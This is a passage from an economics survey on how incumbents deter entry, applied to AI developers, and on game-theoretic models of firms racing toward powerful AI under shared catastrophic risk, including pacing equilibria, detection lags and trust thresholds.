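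Das Varma and De Stefano (2022) point out in *Entry Deterrence, Concentration, and Merger Policy* that a trade association could divide the cost of keeping a newcomer out, though competition authorities might prosecute it for doing so. A merger has a similar effect. If two of the three incumbents merged, kept their joint profit of 60, and still stood to lose a quarter of it to entry, they would have 15 at stake, just enough to justify paying the whole cost. The merging firms need not be competitors. Comcast and Time Warner Cable, which proposed to merge in 2014, served different parts of the United States but faced the same rivals in streaming video. Both would have gained if regulators had let them slow those rivals' traffic, and a merged company would have had more reason to lobby for permission.

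However, Gilbert and Vives (1986), in *Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem*, found that incumbents may do too much to keep a newcomer out, rather than free riding on each other. In their model, incumbents deter entry by committing to produce so much that the price would be too low for the newcomer to recover its entry cost. Each incumbent wants to produce as much of this extra output as possible because it can sell it at a profit.

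Two incumbents can end up keeping a newcomer out even when both would earn more by letting it in. Suppose they have no production costs, and the price falls in a straight line as output rises. To keep the newcomer out, they must together supply 90% of what customers would take if the product were free. Set each incumbent's profit at 100 if they let the newcomer in. One incumbent can then raise its own profit to 102 by expanding enough to keep the newcomer out, which leaves the other with 60. If the two share the larger output equally, they earn 81 each. Neither will then cut back alone, because the newcomer would enter and the firm that cut back would earn only 68.

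The result changes if the incumbents' products differ enough. An incumbent that produces more to deter entry then lowers mainly its own price, so it may prefer that a rival produce the extra output. Kovenock and Roy show that incumbents can then do too little to deter entry, although Gilbert and Vives's result still holds when products differ only moderately.

Nolan (1999), in *Predatory Pricing in an Oligopolistic Framework*, found a stronger free-rider problem in price wars meant to drive out a financially weak firm. In that model, when one of three firms exits, each survivor's profit more than doubles, yet each would rather the other cut its prices. If their products differ enough, two strong firms attack less often than a monopolist would. Nolan's example is the British newspaper market of the 1990s, where The Times cut its price in what Nolan describes as an attempt to drive out The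 Independent. The Guardian, which competed with The Independent from the other side, refused to cut its own price, and Nolan thinks this partly explains why The Independent survived.

Free riding can also return when incumbents do not know exactly how much spending will keep a newcomer out. Waldman (1987), in *Noncooperative Entry Deterrence, Uncertainty, and the Free Rider Problem*, showed that they may then spend too little, though only for some types of spending. Ferrett (2004) found that incumbents investing abroad to keep outsiders from entering their industry also invested less than would have been best for them as a group, and that deterrence was feasible only in markets of intermediate size.

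How much AI incumbents can be expected to do to keep newcomers out therefore depends on the method. A developer that builds more data centers and sells cheap access to its models discourages newcomers while earning revenue. It may do more of this than is good for the incumbents as a group, especially if customers see their models as interchangeable. Lawsuits, lobbying and investigations of copying bring in no sales, so each developer has more reason to leave them to the others.

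### Weakest-link deterrence

In the examples so far, it does not matter which incumbent pays as long as the total is large enough, but some kinds of protection work only if every incumbent takes part. A newcomer that needs only one source of model outputs for distillation will go to the developer that guards its model least. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least careful member sets the level of protection for the whole group.

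Suppose again that each of three incumbents would lose 7.5 if the newcomer entered, and that each can block copying of its own model at a cost of 4. If all three pay, each is 3.5 better off than if the newcomer had entered. If one does not pay, the newcomer enters anyway and the other two have wasted their money. An incumbent should therefore pay only if it thinks there is more than a 53% chance that both of the others will. If their choices are independent, it must be at least 73% confident in each of them. With five incumbents and the same costs and losses, it must be at least 85% confident in each of the other four.

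This is an assurance game, so each incumbent has more reason to adopt protections if it expects the others to do so, whereas in ordinary free riding it would have less. Incumbents could therefore gain a lot just by showing one another that their protections are in place.

Reassurance is not enough if one incumbent has little to lose from entry. Suppose entry would cost the third developer only 3, perhaps because it earns most of its money elsewhere. It will not spend 4 on protection, however much it trusts the others. The other two would gain by paying it the difference, but that would require an explicit agreement.

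An incumbent may even profit from helping the newcomer. *Entry Deterrence in a Duopoly Market* (Dana and Spier, 2007) models a newcomer that has no cost advantage and cannot reach customers on its own. It produces its goods, then offers them to two incumbents. Each incumbent will pay for the goods because it can profit from selling them and because buying them keeps them from its rival. This bidding can make entry profitable, even though both incumbents would be better off if neither bought. A start-up that had already trained a model could try offering it to two competing cloud companies in the same way.

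### Threats and reputation

Incumbents could avoid much of this expense if a threat alone kept newcomers out. But carrying out the threat is expensive, and newcomers know it. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) examined this problem through a story about a chain store with branches in 20 towns.

In each of 20 towns, one after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop to compete with a chain store. If it stays out, it earns 1 and the chain store earns 5. If it enters and the chain store shares the market, both earn 2. If the chain store starts a price war, both earn 0. Fighting the first few competitors seems sensible, because a chain store that deterred the other 17 by fighting the first three would earn 85, while one that shared every market would earn 40.

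But the store has no reason to fight in the last town, because there is no later competitor to deter. The last competitor knows this and enters whatever happened before. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore cannot deter the twentieth competitor, so the store will not fight there either. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so all 20 competitors enter and the store never fights. Selten called this a paradox because the logic seemed sound but the predicted behavior seemed implausible.

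David Kreps and Robert Wilson offered a solution, as did Milgrom and Roberts (1981) in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. Selten's argument requires every competitor to be certain that the store would rather share a market than fight. In the newer models, competitors have a slight doubt. Kreps and Wilson allow a small chance that the store profits from fighting, while Milgrom and Roberts allow a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting. An ordinary store can now gain by imitating an aggressive one. If it shares a market even once, competitors learn that it is ordinary, and later ones will enter. It therefore fights early on, and competitors that foresee this stay out.

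Even a small chance that the store is truly aggressive deters competitors if many towns remain. With Selten's payoffs, a competitor stays out if it thinks a price war is more likely than not. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the initial chance needed to deter entry then halves with each additional town remaining. If competitors start out believing this chance is 1%, the first 14 of the 20 stay out, and the first challenge comes with six towns left.

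Milgrom and Roberts suggest that reputation may have mattered in the American coffee market. Procter & Gamble faced fierce price wars when it brought its Folger's brand to the eastern United States, where it competed with Maxwell House. Those price wars may have been central to the company's decision not to enter New York City.

AI developers would find such a reputation harder to use than a chain store does. A chain store collects the whole benefit of its fights, but if one developer attacks a start-up, its rivals share the benefit of scaring off the next one. Each developer therefore has a reason to leave the fighting to others, as with other forms of deterrence. Milgrom and Roberts also allow for entrants that would come in even if they were certain to face a price war, and a state-backed AI company could be one. On the other hand, a steady supply of start-ups and open-weight publishers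 makes a reputation more valuable, because an incumbent can use it many times.

### Cross-licensing

Incumbents sometimes have to choose between restraining competition among themselves and keeping others out. *Optimal Cross-Licensing Arrangements* (Choi and Gerlach, 2018) shows this for companies that license patents to each other. Two incumbents compete in a shared market, where each needs the other's patents, and each also has a market of its own. Each pays the other an agreed royalty on every unit it sells in the shared market. The royalty raises both firms' costs per sale, so they charge higher prices, but they get the money back from each other. A high enough royalty gives them the same joint profit as a monopoly.

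The royalty becomes a problem when a newcomer enters one incumbent's market. The incumbent can sue, but a court might declare its patent invalid. The other incumbent would then stop paying it royalties, but it would still have to pay royalties to the other incumbent. The more the incumbents charge each other, the more a firm risks by suing, and the less a newcomer has to fear a lawsuit.

Suppose that the incumbents have no production costs, the newcomer's cost per unit is 30% of the highest price any customer would pay, and the court is equally likely to rule either way. On a scale where a monopoly in one market earns 250, the incumbent would gain 62 by winning the case. With the royalty that maximizes profit in the shared market, losing would cost it 97, so it does not sue and the newcomer can enter safely. If the incumbents cut the royalty by almost half, losing costs only 62 and the threat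 to sue becomes credible. Each incumbent then earns 122 instead of 125 in the shared market, a much smaller loss than the 62 that the newcomer would take from one of them.

A newcomer with very high costs takes little business from the incumbent, so the incumbents are better off keeping the high royalty and letting it in. If the newcomer's costs are low, it does so much damage that the incumbent would sue even with the high royalty.

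Entry into the shared market adds a free-rider problem. One successful lawsuit protects both incumbents, but only the one that sues puts its patent at risk, so each prefers the other to go to court. The problem shrinks as the royalty the incumbents charge each other falls, and disappears when there is no royalty. Companies that license their patents to each other for nothing may therefore seem to be competing freely when they are better prepared to exclude newcomers.

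The incumbents could have both high prices and a credible threat if they pooled their patents. The pool would sue on their behalf and keep sharing its revenue equally even if a court struck down one member's patent. Choi and Gerlach note that competition authorities can weaken the pool by requiring its members to also license their patents separately.

The numbers would be different for AI developers, which may rely more on contracts and control of access than on patents. But the same conflict could arise if they paid each other to use their models or data under rights that no court had tested. Each would have a reason to avoid suing a company that copied it, because losing could also end its income from the other incumbents.

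## Theory: races in which one disaster would ruin every developer

As the earlier payoff tables illustrate, a large enough shared danger can turn a race from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But even a disaster that would end every developer's profits, no matter who caused it, can give them little reason to hold back.

### When a shared danger fails to restrain

The threat of a disaster that everyone would suffer influences a developer's choice only if that choice changes the chance of the disaster. Suppose a developer expects its rival to build an unsafe system regardless. It will then suffer any disaster whether it races or not, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its decision. The decision depends only on who would win if there is no disaster.

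*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its "suicide region", firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. This contradicts the intuition from nuclear deterrence that players will restrain themselves if the shared catastrophe is large enough. Unlike a shared catastrophe, legal liability falls on the firm that deployed the system, so in this model well-designed liability deters unsafe deployment. It also reduces the risk of disasters that no court would survive, because these would come from the same failures as smaller ones.

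### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

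Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than letting an equally careful rival win. But the team already wins one race in n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ/(en),

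or when s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. The table shows the chance of disaster with µ at 2 and e at 1, including the cases where teams know more.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

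Information also raises the risk. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts its safety just enough to make it pointless for the runner-up to compete. The leader's safety level equals the capability gap between them divided by the level of enmity, e, so with a gap of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 70%. However, the teams in this model choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to reward a careful rival or retaliate against a careless one.

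### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety delays the firm's AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

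A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. The first firm to reach AGI gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 100 if there is one. Each firm's chance of being first is proportional to its spending on speed. The chance of catastrophe is proportional to the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed. The example leaves out how long the race takes.

If a firm spends a little more on speed, it is more likely to win instead of a rival. This is worth 100 × (1 − d), where d is the chance of catastrophe. The cost of a catastrophe does not appear in this gain, because an equally careless rival would have been just as likely to cause one. The extra speed also makes the firm's own AGI more dangerous, but this matters only if the firm wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. With N firms, the two effects balance when

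d/(1 − d) = ½(1 − 1/N).

| Firms | Chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |

The critical market size in this example is three firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues prove that their model also has a critical size. Firms can expect to gain from AGI when the market is smaller than that, but in a larger market they race even though they expect to lose.

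No firm gains by quitting. With four firms racing, each expects a payoff of −9. A firm that quit would expect −25, because the other three would keep racing and it would face a 25% chance of losing 100 with no chance of the prize. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

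The same calculation applies to entrants. A firm that stays out of a race among three others expects −25, and joining improves this to −9, so the firm gains by entering if entry costs it less than 16. Its entry lowers each incumbent's expected payoff from 0 to −9. A shared danger can therefore attract newcomers even when the incumbents expect to gain nothing, a prospect that would deter entry in an ordinary market.

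### Mergers, commitments and public projects

In the example, merging five firms into two would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 20%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but lowers the risk of catastrophe when the market is below the critical size and raises it when the market is above that size.

A plausible explanation is that AGI will arrive soon in any case if firms are well funded, so they have less reason to hurry or delay it. Below the critical size, firms hurry because they expect to gain, and extra resources let them be more careful. Above it, they stall because they expect to lose, and extra resources make them less cautious.

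Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few developers. Dziuda favors policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Such policies would also serve the incumbents' commercial interests.

A firm can also make the race safer by binding itself to go slower. Suppose one of two firms in the example commits to halving the share of its resources it spends on speed. Its rival's best reply is to cut its own share by a little over a fifth. The chance of catastrophe falls from 20% to 13%. The committed firm's expected payoff rises from 20 to 22, and its rival's rises to 38. Both gain, but each would much rather the other made the commitment. The commitment must be binding, since the firm could do even better by speeding up again once its rival had slowed.

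If common rules bound every developer, none would have to slow down first. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety. A developer may therefore lobby for such rules because it wants to race less, rather than out of public spirit or to exclude newcomers.

The economists also see merit in a government project that puts safety before speed. It might reach AGI first and safely, and they find that it can encourage private firms to be more cautious. But the benefit depends on the circumstances, because a public project is also another competitor. Suppose such a project joined the two firms in the example, with the same resources as each firm, and spent a quarter as large a share of them on speed as the firms originally did. The firms would then spend slightly more on speed, and the chance of catastrophe would fall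 only from 20% to about 19%.

### Does another competitor always add danger?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reached a different conclusion about the number of firms. In its model, each firm decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make its product stronger, but if any firm goes beyond an unknown limit, a catastrophe strikes them all. A firm that is more careful than the most reckless one weakens its own product without making anybody safer. All firms therefore end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the firm most eager to win.

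As with the weakest-link protections against copying, this can produce several equilibria. There is always an equilibrium in which every developer takes the greatest possible risk. It is the only equilibrium if a small advantage is decisive enough, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

But in Polborn's model, the race is most dangerous with two competitors and becomes safer as more join. If a firm's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its product, making the product 1% stronger raises that chance by 0.25 percentage points against one equal rival, but by only 0.16 points against four. With more rivals, a firm therefore gains less from loosening the restrictions to strengthen its product. The danger of doing so hardly changes, because a catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it was going to win.

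The two analyses disagree because they make different assumptions about whether a losing developer's carelessness matters. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a team with many rivals can reason that its own corner-cutting will probably make no difference. Polborn assumes that every firm puts its system to use, so any of them can cause a disaster. Polborn's assumption is closer to the present industry, where many developers release powerful models. A race to build a single decisive system would be closer to what Armstrong and colleagues assume.

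*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms may deploy too early because they want a first-mover advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. They may also enter too late, because each would like a rival to find out first whether the technology is safe. Waiting makes sense only for a firm that would survive the failure of its rival's experiment, so such delay is more likely when accidents would be limited than when one disaster would end every firm's profits.

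### A race against a moving safety threshold

Real developers can watch one another and change course, so a model of their behavior needs to include decisions made over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) built such a model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. They asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

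At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so pausing leaves it unchanged. Meanwhile, a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A firm that races gains on the threshold, and one that advances at speed g keeps pace with it.

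The danger depends only on the more capable firm's position. There is no risk while that firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The disaster hazard, the rate at which a disaster may strike, can grow as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because the existing technology stays above the threshold until safety catches up.

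A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate

exp(aA − bB), with a > b > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate b. Development costs nothing. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate a − b. If both keep level with the safety threshold, each firm's profit grows at the slower rate g(a − b), but without risk.

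Suppose that the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, and that each currently earns profit at a rate of 1. If they discount future profit at rate r, pacing forever is worth

1 / [r − g(a − b)]

to each of them. If the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold, racing forever is worth

1 / [r − (a − b) + λ].

For a hazard that grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

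Let a = 2, b = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. If one unit of time is ten years, the firms discount the future at 30% a year, and their profits grow by 10% a year when both race and by 5% when both pace. A hazard of 0.4 then means a risk of 4% a year. Pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.40, and racing is worth 1/(2 + λ).

### Racing, pacing and the two cutoffs

The racing strategy is to develop at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on a firm's position. A firm that is behind races to catch up. A leader may race for a while, but then waits for its rival unless it would lose too much by waiting. Tied firms race up to the safety threshold and then advance only as the threshold rises. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are too far above it, they race. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, "too far" means safety would need more than about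 15 months to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem gives two cutoffs for the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which firms respond only to their current positions leads to permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold.
- Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, or exactly at either cutoff, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

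In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

Each cutoff is the profit growth a firm loses by slowing from full speed to the speed of safety. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)a, here 1. If both firms slow down, each loses only (1 − g)(a − b), here 0.5, because its rival's slowdown offsets part of the loss. A hazard of 0.9 falls between these cutoffs, so slowing down is worthwhile if both firms do it but not if only one does.

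When the hazard is 0.4, no threat could make the firms pace forever. A firm that always develops at full speed never falls behind a rival that started level with it, so it can secure at least the racing payoff of 0.42 whatever its rival does. Coordination would not help either, since both firms prefer racing. Yet the chance of disaster within ten years is about one in three. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. As Fudenberg and Koh note, firms that also counted the harm to society would pace more readily.

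Fierce rivalry can make pacing easier in this model. If b is nearly as large as a, the firms' progress almost cancels out when both race, so they give up little by slowing down together. The lower cutoff is then close to zero, but the upper cutoff does not change, so racing remains an equilibrium at the same levels of risk.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 rules out racing. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium at low levels of risk even when safety advances almost as fast as the developers can.

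Patience matters less for pacing than for price restraint. The discount rate does not affect the cutoffs if the hazard is constant, but if the hazard grows with distance, patience makes pacing more attractive because the worst dangers of a race come later.

Firms can also pace with a trigger strategy, in which both keep their progress level with safety until one stops doing so, after which both race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. Unlike the price-cutter in earlier models, a defector gains nothing before its rival responds, because each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress.

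Firms that discount the future only lightly may do even better by taking turns to develop than by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this is possible if r + λ is less than a, which is not the case in the example.

### Why a leader may wait for its rival

The pacing strategy requires a leader to give up its lead. Suppose the hazard is 0.9, the leader is at the safety threshold, and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the speed of safety while its rival races, the rival catches up in two years. The leader's payoff, per unit of its initial profit, depends on what happens next.

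| The leader's choice and what follows | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| It waits, and both firms then pace | 0.370 |
| It races at once, and so does its rival | 0.345 |
| It waits, and both firms then race | 0.340 |

The leader gains from waiting if it leads to lasting restraint. The follower has no reason to stop while it is behind, because its progress adds no danger until it reaches the frontier. Catching up quickly also brings joint pacing closer and gives the leader more reason to wait. In this example, the leader would race instead if the follower needed more than about six years to catch up.

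If the rival will race regardless, waiting gains the leader only two safe years. The rival then catches up and passes the threshold, and the leader faces the same danger as before but no longer has a lead. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

One firm therefore cannot move the pair from racing to pacing on its own. Both would prefer pacing, as in the assurance game, but a firm gains from slowing down only if the other changes its plans too. Above the upper cutoff, the problem is smaller because a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The safe interval is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up.

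### What the pacing model leaves out

The model has two firms, and no others can enter. A newcomer would start as a distant follower. If the same reasoning applies with more firms, incumbents would wait for a newcomer that could soon catch up, but not for one that needed many years. They would face the same decision with each new entrant.

Fudenberg and Koh's model does not support the idea that a single developer would be safer. With a hazard of 0.9, a firm without any rival would race, because no rival's progress would offset the profit growth it gained from racing. In Polborn's model, a single developer would choose a safer level than competing developers would. The results differ because greater strength raises profit in Polborn's model only by helping a firm beat its rivals, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it also makes the whole market more valuable.

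Safety also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. They cannot spend money on it, whereas safety spending is the central decision in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If racing drew researchers away from safety work, the threshold would rise more slowly during a race than during restraint. If more capable AI helped with safety research, a pause could also slow the threshold's rise. Either effect could change which strategies are equilibria.

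Finally, both firms know the hazard and agree on where the threshold is. In the example, a developer that puts the risk at 4% a year wants to race, and one that puts it at 9% would rather pace if its rival did. Such estimates are hard to get right. Polborn recalls that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance that it would destroy the earth had been more than about three in a million. Physicists calculated a slightly lower chance, and the project continued. Polborn calls that precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists were using the right model. An early hydrogen bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as calculated because the designers had treated one ingredient of the fuel as nearly inert.

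## Theory: hidden progress, distrust and the single defector

Developers can work on a model for months before they release it, so a rival may not notice immediately that one of them has started racing. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* therefore extends its pacing model with a detection lag, L, during which new capabilities stay inside the company. When they reach the market, they begin to earn profit and create danger, and the rival sees them for the first time.

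### How long a lag pacing can survive

Suppose two firms are pacing and one secretly switches to full speed. Its rival notices nothing for a time L and goes on advancing at the speed of safety, g. The defector advances at speed 1, so when the rival finds out, the defector is ahead by

L(1 − g).

The rival then races too, but it cannot go faster than the defector, so the defector keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

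Whether this temptation destroys pacing depends on the hazard. If the hazard is below the lower of the model's two cutoffs, (1 − g)(a − b), firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, (1 − g)a, they can sustain pacing at every lag, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that nobody is watching. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain pacing only up to a maximum lag.

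Take the earlier example, with a = 2, b = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9. Pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit. The defector in effect discounts its profits at 3 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.5 = 2.4 while its rival paces, and at 2.9 once both race. Defecting is therefore worth

1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)e^(−2.4L).

This rises from 0.34 with no lag to 0.40 when the lag L is about 0.61, and to 0.42 when the lag is very long. Each firm would rather defect if L is above about 0.61.

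A unit of time is how long a firm working at full speed takes to add one unit of capability. If that is ten years, as in the earlier example, the hazard is 9% a year and the maximum lag is about six years. The defector would then gain a lead of about three years of full-speed work, raising its profit 36% above what it would earn in a race between equals. The maximum lag is much shorter if the danger is smaller.

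| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

The six-year limit applies to a slow-moving industry, because it depends on how much a firm can develop before its rival finds out. If a unit of time lasted one year instead of ten, progress, discounting and danger would all run ten times as fast, and the limit would shrink to about seven months.

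Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the companies. This commitment makes pacing possible but not certain, because racing by both firms is also an equilibrium at any lag. The temptation to defect may also be stronger than in their model, where hidden capabilities earn nothing until release, because an AI developer can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research.

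### How far two rivals go before they stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied a starker choice. Two firms start level and advance at the same speed, and each decides only when to stop permanently. A disaster can strike only while the frontier is moving, as if reaching some unknown level of technology would trigger it. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profit from what they have built.

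A firm that continues raises its future profit at some rate but risks losing everything at the hazard rate, so it wants to stop once the hazard rate exceeds its rate of gain. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the frontier ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too.

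Neither firm goes past the upper limit, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and gain nothing by continuing alone. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for market share. Progress raises the value of a firm's own product at a rate of 0.3. When the firms are level, progress also raises the firm's profit at a rate of 0.5 by winning customers from its rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows with the technology, t, as 0.2e^(0.4t). It reaches the combined gain of 0.8 when t is about 3.5, which is the upper limit on t.

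If the firms could bind themselves to stop together, they would ignore the 0.5, because neither wins customers when both advance. They would stop when the hazard reached 0.3.

| Where the technology stops | Level reached | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Where a binding agreement would put it | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit without an agreement | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit without an agreement | 3.5 | 78% |

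In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case, both firms go all the way to the upper limit. Perfect visibility thus rules out an endless race, but firms still gain by taking a rival's customers, so they go far beyond the point where both would like to stop.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions that stopping is irreversible and that it ends the danger. If firms could restart, the threat to do so could support an earlier stop, but it could also sustain a race beyond the upper limit. If the technology stayed dangerous after development ended, firms would bear most of the risk whether they stopped or not. They would then weigh their gain only against the growth of the hazard, and stop when the gain fell below λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard λ rises. Firms already facing a severe risk would have little more to lose by adding to it, and in the example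 this ratio never exceeds 0.4, so the upper limit disappears.

### The wish to stop second

A firm may not learn at once that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped first loses profit because its rival keeps progressing, and the rival may still cause a disaster that ruins them both.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a technology that has already passed the upper limit, so both firms would gain by stopping immediately. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, the hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. If time is measured in years, racing carries a 63% chance of disaster within the first year. The values below are per unit of current profit.

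| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| It stops now and its rival never does | 0.74 |

Even with so much to gain, racing forever is an equilibrium if it takes a rival more than 15 years on average to learn that a firm has stopped. In that case, a firm that stopped would expect a disaster long before its rival noticed.

If news travels faster than that, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. They may therefore play a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop while the frontier keeps moving. Fudenberg and Koh show that if detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average lag. A firm has little reason to hold out for long when it would gain only a few weeks' advantage over a rival that stopped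 first.

The 15-year limit suggests that slow news alone is a minor obstacle when racing is this dangerous. But the limit assumes each firm is certain the other will stop when it learns the news.

### Three zones of trust

Fudenberg and Koh remove that certainty by adding a "crazy type", a firm that never stops, whatever its rival does. The idea comes from Kreps and Wilson's model of a chain store's reputation. Trust here means the probability, p, that a firm assigns to its rival being rational, and so willing to stop under the right conditions.

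Two rational firms can both stop at the same moment, perhaps because it is an obvious focal point, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out.

In both cases, if the rival turns out to be crazy, the firm gets 0.74 instead of the 1.18 it would have had by racing, a loss of 0.44. Trust must be high enough for the possible gain to outweigh this loss.

- **Stopping together.** The alternative is to keep going and stop only after confirming that the rival has stopped. If the average lag is two years, this is worth 5.45 against a rational rival, compared with 10 for stopping at once. The firm stops if p × 4.55 is at least (1 − p) × 0.44, which requires trust of 8.7%.
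- **Stopping first.** The alternative is to race forever, which is worth 1.18. With the same lag, stopping first is worth 3.24 if the rival is rational and follows. The firm stops if p × 2.07 is at least (1 − p) × 0.44, which requires trust of 17.4%.

These two thresholds divide trust into three zones. Below 8.7%, no firm stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain even if both firms are in fact rational. Between 8.7% and 17.4%, it is an equilibrium for two rational firms to both stop immediately, and also for both to race forever.

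Above 17.4%, an endless race between two rational firms becomes unlikely. Its probability is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). If each firm thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as crazy, this upper bound is about 4%. A rival that is actually crazy still leads to disaster in every zone.

The thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example that even a small chance of ending it is valuable. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, and the same two-year lag, firms never stop if trust is below 38%. As in an assurance game, firms need more trust to stop when the danger is smaller.

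### Why faster detection can backfire

Faster news benefits a firm that stops first, because its rival will follow sooner. But when both firms are supposed to stop at the same time, faster news makes each more tempted to wait and check on the other, because checking takes less time. If both wait for confirmation, neither stops. The table shows how much trust each way of stopping requires in the example.

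| Average lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |
| None | 100% | 4.7% |

Two firms with trust of 8.3% can stop together if the detection lag is four years. If better monitoring cuts the lag to two years or one, they trust each other too little to stop either together or one after the other, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At six months, early stopping becomes possible again, but now one firm may be willing to stop first, with the other following.

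The recovery is only partial. With a six-month detection lag, two rational firms may still race forever in some equilibria, with a probability of up to 89%. Instant detection lowers this maximum to 30%, and only more trust can lower it further.

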